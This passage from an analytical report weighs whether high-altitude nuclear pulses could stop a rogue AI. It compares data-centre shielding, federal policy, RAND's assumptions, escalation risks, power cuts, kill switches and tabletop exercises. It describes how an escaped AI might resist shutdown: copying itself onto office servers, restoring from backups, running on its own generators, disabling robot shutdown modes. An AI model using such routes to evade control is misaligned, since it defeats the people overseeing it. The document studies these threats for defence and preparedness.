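Critics are harsher. Gurevich (2023), in *Public Comment*, told the Department of Energy that at least a hundred organisations were working on the problem, more than 50 of them in the United States. In almost the same words, TACDA's *EMP Protection of Civilian Critical Infrastructure* (2024) asks why civilian infrastructure is "still unprotected anywhere in the world" after 50 years of study. The protected control centres make that an exaggeration, but the complaint that research has far outpaced construction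 seems fair.

Ordinary homes offer very little shielding. A wooden house lets in essentially the whole field, and a masonry one lets in more than half. Mobile phones and battery radios would probably survive, but in CISA's model the mains adapters of unprotected cordless telephones fail across 78 per cent of the United States. A household can reduce its losses cheaply by unplugging spare devices and using surge protectors, but it can't do much to protect the water supply.

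Data centres matter most for AI, but the evidence about them is weak. Vermeer suggests that the materials and design of large computing sites may shield them especially well, but he gives no measurements. CISA estimates, as a rule of thumb, that a windowless concrete building provides about 10 dB of shielding and one with metal siding about 20 dB. Large data centres also tend to have optical fibre, battery backup and generators, which are much of what CISA recommends for Level 2. But they also have large cooling openings and heavy power cables running in from outside, and their generators usually start through the kind of automatic switch that CISA warns about.

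Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres, and Porter (2025), in *As AI Booms, US Ignores One Threat That Could Turn Off Everything*, asks how many of them include protection against a pulse. He gives no figure. His article is an opinion piece that calls for more protection, and it wrongly attributes the estimate of 90 per cent deaths to the EMP Commission's 2008 report, when it came from a hearing that year. His question is still a good one, because shielding a building during construction is much easier than adding a shield later.

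### Federal action since 2016

The EMP Commission's 2008 report contained more than 90 recommendations, mostly for the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. GAO reviewed the two departments' progress in 2016 and found that they had produced research, guidelines and standards. But Homeland Security hadn't decided which of its offices was responsible for the problem, and neither department had reported identifying the most critical parts of the grid. Both departments accepted GAO's recommendations.

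Many more plans followed. In January 2017 the Department of Energy published an action plan with five goals, including identifying the most important infrastructure and testing ways to protect it. The *EMP Task Force Strategic Recommendations Report* (2019), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, lists all five.

In October 2018 Homeland Security released its own strategy. It described federal information on the subject as "largely stove-piped" (offices weren't sharing what they knew), according to the homeland security news site HSToday. An executive order in March 2019 required agencies to share information, plan according to risk and prioritize research.

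Later in 2019, NERC's *EMP Task Force* left how companies would recover their costs to separate discussions with the relevant authorities. American electricity companies often need a regulator's permission to pass such costs on to customers, so a company that acted early might have had to pay for the work itself.

In 2022 Homeland Security published advice on shielding. According to WaterISAC's notice for water companies, *EMP Shielding Best Practices for Critical Infrastructure*, the main idea is to group the most urgent equipment behind one barrier instead of protecting each item separately. Where an interruption is tolerable, a passage quoted in Defense One (2022) allows cheaper measures, such as restarting a system or repairing it with spare parts. CISA's *Resilient Power Best Practices for Critical Facilities and Sites* (2022) followed in November and includes a chapter on electromagnetic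 threats.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered a national resilience strategy by July and a policy on critical infrastructure by October. In early December, Porter wrote that the government didn't appear to have published either one. *EMP/HEMP Resilience* (2026), a presentation from the telecommunications standards body ATIS, compares military protection with what civilian sites need and recommends hardening those sites "at the appropriate level".

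Most of this federal work consisted of studies, plans and voluntary advice. It helped owners who had already decided to buy protection, but gave other owners little reason to buy it.

### Why protection may favour the side with fewer sites

A few large sites are easier to protect than a whole society. If a hostile AI depended on ten data centres, shielding those ten might be enough to protect it. The people opposing it would need working power, water, telephones, hospitals and food deliveries across an entire country. They would have to protect thousands of sites with different owners and then inspect the shields for decades.

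The difference in cost is less clear. If each of the ten data centres cost $10 billion, military-level protection at 1 to 5 per cent of the construction cost would add $1 billion to $5 billion in total. By CenterPoint's estimates, protecting 10,000 substations would cost less than $1 billion with shielded modules or more than $10 billion with new control houses. Protecting the substations could therefore cost less than protecting the data centres.

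However, the percentage probably overstates the cost for an AI data centre. The price of a steel shell depends on the size of the building and the number of cables entering it, while much of the data centre's price is for its chips. The substations are also only a small part of what people need. The side with fewer sites probably has an advantage, but the published estimates are too rough to show how large it is.

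The advantage would disappear if the AI didn't depend on a few sites. An AI that had copied itself onto ordinary servers in offices and universities would have only the protection those buildings already had.

It would also shrink if the data centres couldn't run for long without outside help. A data centre using 100 megawatts would need 72 million kilowatt-hours to run for the 30 days that CISA recommends at Level 3, or about 18 million litres of diesel at roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre. A site that stored less would depend on the grid or on fuel deliveries, however good its shielding.

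Society might need to protect fewer sites than it seems. If operators could restart the grid from a limited number of protected sites, most other equipment would need only cheap surge protection and a stock of spares. CISA's model partly supports this. In it, 20 dB of shielding prevents nearly all damage to equipment on Ethernet cables, and CISA thinks many sites could reach that level with small, inexpensive changes.

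People also decide which buildings get shielding. An AI that escaped control would start with whatever protection the data centres' owners had already paid for. Adding more would take steel, contractors and months of visible building work.

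## Would a pulse hurt a hostile AI more than it hurts people?

Whether HEMP would hurt an AI more than it hurt people depends on more than shielding. Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold for HEMP to be a viable answer to a rogue AI, and one of them concerns which side it would hurt more.

### Vermeer's four assumptions

The pulse would first have to damage enough of the electronics the AI relied on. Vermeer considers this highly uncertain and sees no practical way to settle it, because buildings weaken the field and many devices already have some protection against static electricity. He thinks HEMP might do more to disrupt the grid, which would deprive the AI of power even if its processors survived.

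The attacker would also need enough weapons of suitable design and the means to deliver them. Vermeer assumes the United States could find enough for a fairly small number of known places, such as all the data centres in one country. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of explosions.

The third assumption is that a pulse would hurt the AI more than it hurts people. Vermeer writes that crippling the computers, telephones and power supply people needed to fight the AI would be "extremely counterproductive" if it could carry on through shielded robots or restore itself from backups. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to hold back from a massive counterattack.

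Vermeer concludes that the four assumptions may be extremely unlikely to all hold, especially if the effect has to be worldwide. If people knew where the AI was running, he expects that other measures would work better, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres. He keeps HEMP only as a last resort against an AI with a strong presence in physical machines.

His paper lists assumptions but doesn't give a probability for any of them, or estimate how much each side would lose and how fast each would recover. It recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, but doesn't assess any joint measures.

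Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew a gloomier lesson in *Import AI 436* (2025), writing that humanity could "expect to lose" if it had to fight such a system now. Vermeer did find that the existing tools might not work against an AI that had spread around the world. But he left out local measures, so his paper is better evidence against using HEMP than it is evidence that people would lose.

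### How many bursts it would take

Vermeer calls a field strong if it exceeds 75 per cent of the peak, which is 37.5 kV/m for the usual benchmark peak of 50 kV/m. He estimated from a figure in Savage and colleagues' study that one burst would produce a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland. Most of the exposed area would receive less than half the peak.

The minimum number of bursts is the area to be covered divided by 100,000. Real coverage would need more, because circles must overlap to cover a surface. Even in the most efficient pattern, their combined area is about 21 per cent larger than the surface.

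| Area to cover | Size (km²) | Bursts without overlap | Bursts with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | 8 million | 80 | 97 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million | 150 | 181 |
| All the world's land | 150 million | 1,500 | About 1,800 |

Vermeer estimates 50 to 100 bursts for the contiguous United States and about 150 for a tenth of the world's land, and his arithmetic is sound. Fifty looks optimistic, since each burst would have to cover 160,000 square kilometres with no overlap. The area of strong field is also shaped more like a crescent than a circle, which would waste more of the coverage. Vermeer calls the example of a tenth of the world's land extreme and notional. An AI confined to a few places would need fewer bursts, and one spread over every continent could need more.

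The 75 per cent threshold matters as much as the area, but Vermeer doesn't link it to the level at which any particular machine fails. The laboratory tests damaged computer networks at less than half of 37.5 kV/m, so fewer bursts might be enough to damage computers in wooden buildings.

The threshold may be too low for a well-built data centre. Windowless metal walls could weaken the field enough for its networks to keep working, unless surges came in through the power cables. As a result, 150 bursts might leave many servers working while every wooden house in the same areas received the full field.

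The bursts also couldn't all happen at once, because each explosion ionises the air, and the air has to recover before another burst in the same region can produce a strong pulse. Vermeer says nobody knows how long that would take. The attack would have to come in stages, so foreign governments would have to decide how to react before it was over.

### The risk of nuclear retaliation

Vermeer argues that an attack reaching other countries would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war unless the United States could convince their governments otherwise. The United States would be using its nuclear weapons to cripple those countries' infrastructure, and he thinks even friendly countries might respond in kind.

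In *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), US Army officers Scott Pence and Adam Reynolds argue that a nuclear burst in space is less provocative than one on the ground because it kills nobody directly. They think it could also carry less risk of large-scale escalation.

The comparison is little reassurance here because it concerns a state using a high-altitude burst to gain an advantage in a war, while an attack on a worldwide AI would take dozens or hundreds of explosions over many countries. Even if such an attack were less provocative than destroying a city, it could still start a nuclear war. A government that detected dozens of missiles could not be sure they would all explode in space, and the first pulses might disrupt the communications it needed to find out.

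According to CSIS, the direct radiation from one burst could also affect up to a fifth of the satellites in low orbit. Some governments use satellites to command their nuclear forces, and they might interpret the loss of those satellites as preparation for an attack.

The United States could limit the risk by exploding weapons only above its own territory. But the pulse from a burst near the border would also reach Canada or Mexico, and copies of the AI on other continents would keep running. Alternatively, it could get the consent of other nuclear powers first, which might prevent retaliation. But governments that could agree on a nuclear attack could probably also agree to switch off their own data centres, leaving less reason for the attack.

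### The best case for the pulse

The best argument for HEMP is that people can live without electronics, as they did for nearly all of history, and an AI cannot. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, an online table of 16 ways to stop a hostile superintelligence, sorts them by how much would be lost. It groups electromagnetic pulse with shutting down the power grid and destroying data centres, as methods that would preserve humanity even if civilisation collapsed. If the alternative is extinction, even a terrible loss of life could be better, because survivors can rebuild.

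Pence and Reynolds argue that in war a high-altitude burst does not always harm its user as much as its target, because a side that relies less on vulnerable electronics loses less. An AI relies on electronics as completely as any opponent could.

This is a good argument about humanity's long-term survival, but a weaker one about the months after an attack. Nobody knows how many people alive today could survive without electronics, and the survivors would have to keep fighting the AI while looking for food and water. The argument also depends on the pulse disabling all of the AI's electronics. If some still worked, the AI would be weakened but could recover, and people would have given up much of their own strength.

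The military comparison also depends on distance. The two officers think HEMP is better suited to a target country far from the battlefield than to one where both armies are present. A rogue AI would be in the same cities as the people fighting it and would use the same networks.

### Which side would lose more

A blackout is the effect most likely to hurt an AI badly. EPRI found that one burst could black out several states. EPRI Journal reports that E1 could damage protective relays across an area as large as an interconnection, which could slow recovery. A large data centre running on its own generators would soon need diesel deliveries, which people could refuse to make. A hospital needs far less fuel and would have a better claim to it.

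In a long blackout, an AI that depended on a few very large data centres could lose more of its strength than the best-prepared parts of society would. But waterworks and food suppliers would lose power too, and few could run on generators for long. The AI would be weakened by the lack of electricity, and an electricity company could cause the same effect by disconnecting the data centres.

Direct damage to electronics looks less favourable to people. The laboratory tests found no pulse that would disable computers but leave the electronic controllers in pumps and power stations working, and a data centre may well have better shielding than a waterworks.

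The damage would also be patchy, as Pence and Reynolds stress, which is a serious problem for anyone who needs to eliminate every copy of an AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the pulse had a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of 50 separate sites and that the results were independent. The chance of disabling all 50 would be

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. The results wouldn't be fully independent, because neighbouring sites might lose the same power supply, so the true chance could be higher. But it would be zero if even one working copy lay outside the area of the pulse.

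A copy of an AI that survives on a disk can do nothing until it has suitable machines to run on, and the strongest systems need many. Losing most of its processors could slow an AI or stop it from running for a time. HEMP is therefore better suited to reducing an AI's capacity than to eradicating it.

The AI would probably recover faster than people if it had working computers in other countries. It could resume most of its work there without waiting for repairs, whereas people depend on local services, such as a city's water supply, that can't be moved abroad. The AI's advantage would be smaller if the pulse destroyed most of the world's advanced processors, because replacing them would require factories, power and transport that people might still control.

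Infrastructure could also be harder for people to repair in future than it is today. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that after an attack by hijacked robots, trained repair workers might be scarce if robots had taken over much of that work. HEMP could leave a society with the same shortage by disabling the robots before anyone had trained people to replace them.

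HEMP would probably hurt people more than it would hurt an AI with copies in several countries. It might hurt the AI more if the AI ran in a few large, poorly shielded data centres in one region and had no control over robots or industry. But in that case people would usually have less destructive ways to stop the AI.

### A simple illustration

A formula can show how both sides' losses change the balance between them. The numbers here are invented, because no study has measured either side's likely losses. If the AI loses a share *a* of its capacity to act and people lose a share *h* of theirs, the AI's strength relative to people changes by a factor of

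R = (1 − a) / (1 − h)

If the AI loses 20 per cent and people lose 60 per cent, R is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the attack doubles the AI's relative strength. If the AI loses 80 per cent and people lose 40 per cent, R is 0.2/0.6, so the AI's relative strength falls to a third of what it was. If both lose the same share, however large, R is 1 and their relative strength doesn't change.

Recovery can reverse the result. In the 80 and 40 per cent case, suppose the AI recovers half of its remaining loss every month, while people take six months to recover half of theirs.

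| Time after the pulse | AI's capacity | People's capacity | AI's relative strength (1 = before the pulse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 1 month | 60% | 64% | 0.93 |
| 2 months | 80% | 68% | 1.17 |
| 3 months | 90% | 72% | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 99% | 80% | 1.23 |

People's advantage lasts a little over five weeks. After that, they're worse off than if they had never used the pulse. They would have to use those five weeks for something decisive, such as finding and disconnecting the AI's remaining computers, while coping with damaged telephones, blocked roads and little electricity.

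The formula leaves out the AI's starting advantage, which might be so large that cutting its relative strength to a third wouldn't help. An AI that started ten times as strong as its opponents would still be more than three times as strong. The formula also combines all losses into a single percentage, as if losing an office network and losing a water supply were the same kind of thing. When food and water fall below a certain level, people die, and those losses are permanent.

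### When an attack could make sense

A HEMP attack would be unnecessary while an AI still needs human industry, because people can fight it with less harm to themselves by withholding electricity, replacement chips and repairs. Once an AI no longer needs people, it must control its own power supply and robots, and the attack might fail because the AI may have protected them.

Vermeer's scenario is closer to the second situation, because he supposes that the AI might survive without human maintainers. That makes his doubts about HEMP easier to understand. After a pulse, an AI that could repair its own machines would recover without human help, while people would have lost much of what they needed to stop it.

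The dilemma has several gaps, the most important being that an AI could gain physical power faster than it could shield the machines that provide it. Millions of robots are already in use, if autonomous cars and drones count as robots, and Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues worry that a software update could turn large numbers of them against people. Those machines would at first have only the shielding their manufacturers had given them, so for a while the AI might be both dangerous and vulnerable. It would still need people, though, until the robots could also run mines, chip factories and power stations.

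Less destructive measures might also be impractical. Workers can disconnect a data centre only if they know the AI is there, and an AI spread across ordinary office computers would be hard to find. A burst doesn't require anyone to identify each machine. Some people who could withhold power or supplies might refuse because they didn't believe the warnings or still found the AI useful.

Less drastic measures can also fail if the risk is detected too late. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A government might therefore still be deciding whether it had an emergency after the point when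 a power cut would have worked.

Given these gaps, there could be a situation in which HEMP would help, but it would probably be brief and hard to recognise. People would need to know that the AI was about to become independent, that its machines were unprotected and that nothing less destructive would stop it. If they were wrong about any of these, they could cripple themselves needlessly.

### Cutting the power to data centres

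A power cut can target the AI's computers and spare most other customers. The company can reverse it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, and it doesn't require a nuclear explosion. By the same formula, a cut that removed 67 per cent of the AI's capacity and 2 per cent of people's would reduce the AI's relative strength to about a third. In the earlier example, HEMP achieved the same reduction only when the AI lost 80 per cent and people lost 40 per cent.

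But a power cut may not shut down an AI completely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many machines. Someone would have to disconnect enough of the right ones at about the same time. Batteries and generators could keep a site running after it lost the grid, and some data centres have their own power stations. A complete shutdown might therefore require the operator's cooperation or sending people to the site, and a government has no authority over data centres abroad.

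If nobody knew which data centres the AI was using, the authorities could cut power to a whole region, which Vermeer also suggests. This would harm hospitals and waterworks, as a blackout caused by a pulse would, but it wouldn't destroy their electronics. Operators could keep some lines live for essential services and would still have working relays and computers when they restored the rest.

Robots need other measures, since many run on batteries. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues suggest requiring manufacturers to build in a safe-shutdown mode that authorised people could trigger by radio. A drone, for example, would land somewhere safe and stay there until someone collected it, giving priority to avoiding people and then to avoiding important infrastructure. The rule would be hard to enforce on malicious manufacturers, and an AI that had taken control of a robot might disable its shutdown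 mode, but this approach would still be far more precise than HEMP.

### Microwave weapons against drones

Armed forces have tested microwave weapons mainly on drones. In April 2025, the British Ministry of Defence announced that soldiers in Wales had brought down two swarms of drones with an experimental radio-wave weapon. It gave the weapon's range as up to one kilometre. That August, the American company Epirus reported that its Leonidas weapon had disabled all 61 drones in a demonstration in Indiana, including 49 at once.

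These were good results, but they came from organisations with an interest in the weapons' success, and the targets were drones at fairly short range. Success against drones is weak evidence that the same weapon could disable a data centre, because a drone often has a plastic body and a server may sit behind metal walls.

Microwave weapons are also limited by the area they can cover. A circle with a one-kilometre radius covers about three square kilometres, so it would take nearly 32,000 such circles to match the 100,000 square kilometres of strong field that Vermeer expects from one nuclear burst. This supports his decision to leave microwave weapons out of a study of worldwide options. They look more useful for defending a power station or hospital against robots and drones that an AI had taken over, though the defenders would have to keep their own electronics out of the beam.

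### The two alternatives in the RAND paper

Vermeer also examined shutting down the Internet and using specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. Both could act worldwide without the physical destruction that HEMP causes, but he found serious problems with each.

Vermeer considered three ways to shut down the Internet: stopping the largest networks from directing traffic, shutting down the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting exchanges and undersea cables. The United States has some advantage with the name system, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top-level servers are American. But that system exists mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI might not need it. Physical disconnection would be more robust, but Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect everything in the time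 available.

An Internet shutdown would at best stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to remove the existing copies from computers, and they would have to do it without the Internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial control systems, but most of the hardware would survive, so people could reconnect it later.

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised program. *Digital vermin* would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A *hunter/killer* AI would search for the rogue system and delete it. He considers such programs more likely to work than his other options, but calls them highly speculative. A program free enough to defeat a rogue AI might also escape human control.

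The hunter/killer could have a large advantage, because people could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to seize computers where it could. HEMP might destroy those data centres, which is a good reason for the order Vermeer proposes, with the specialised programs first, then restrictions on the Internet, and HEMP only if everything else had failed.

### What people chose in simulated crises

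RAND has also asked officials and analysts to respond to an imagined attack by rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-hour exercise, which RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They learned that a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

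The participants first struggled to work out whom they were fighting. They wanted a forceful military response if China was behind the attack, but China's help to lock down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI. They saw these responses as incompatible, and in the first half of the exercise they didn't know which was right. Anyone deciding whether to use HEMP would face the same difficulty, and a mistake could lead to nuclear war.

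Participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In all four runs they wanted to shut down selected machines, but they doubted the government could do it. They lacked a good list of what to unplug and would have needed help from many companies, some of them foreign.

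Once they knew they were facing a rogue AI, participants in every run wanted to attack it. The options they brainstormed ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues don't report that any group chose a pulse, or say whether the participants meant a nuclear one. Every group considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and participants wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any crisis. One group thought the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications, which would make it harder to convince another nuclear power that it was not the target of a launch.

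The exercises are a limited guide to what a government would do. Of the 50 participants, only 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts, many of them from RAND. Only the last group consisted entirely of officials. Vermeer helped write the report on the exercises, so it isn't independent of his paper. The participants also had only two hours and no detailed assessment of what a pulse would do, so the fact that they didn't choose one doesn't show that they considered and rejected it.

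Later exercises in Europe involved more officials but a milder crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, so the officials faced human misuse of AI and had no rogue system to destroy. Their priorities included agreed thresholds for declaring an emergency, regular reviews of cyberdefences, and international arrangements that could start quickly. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what kind of crisis it was instead of responding to it.
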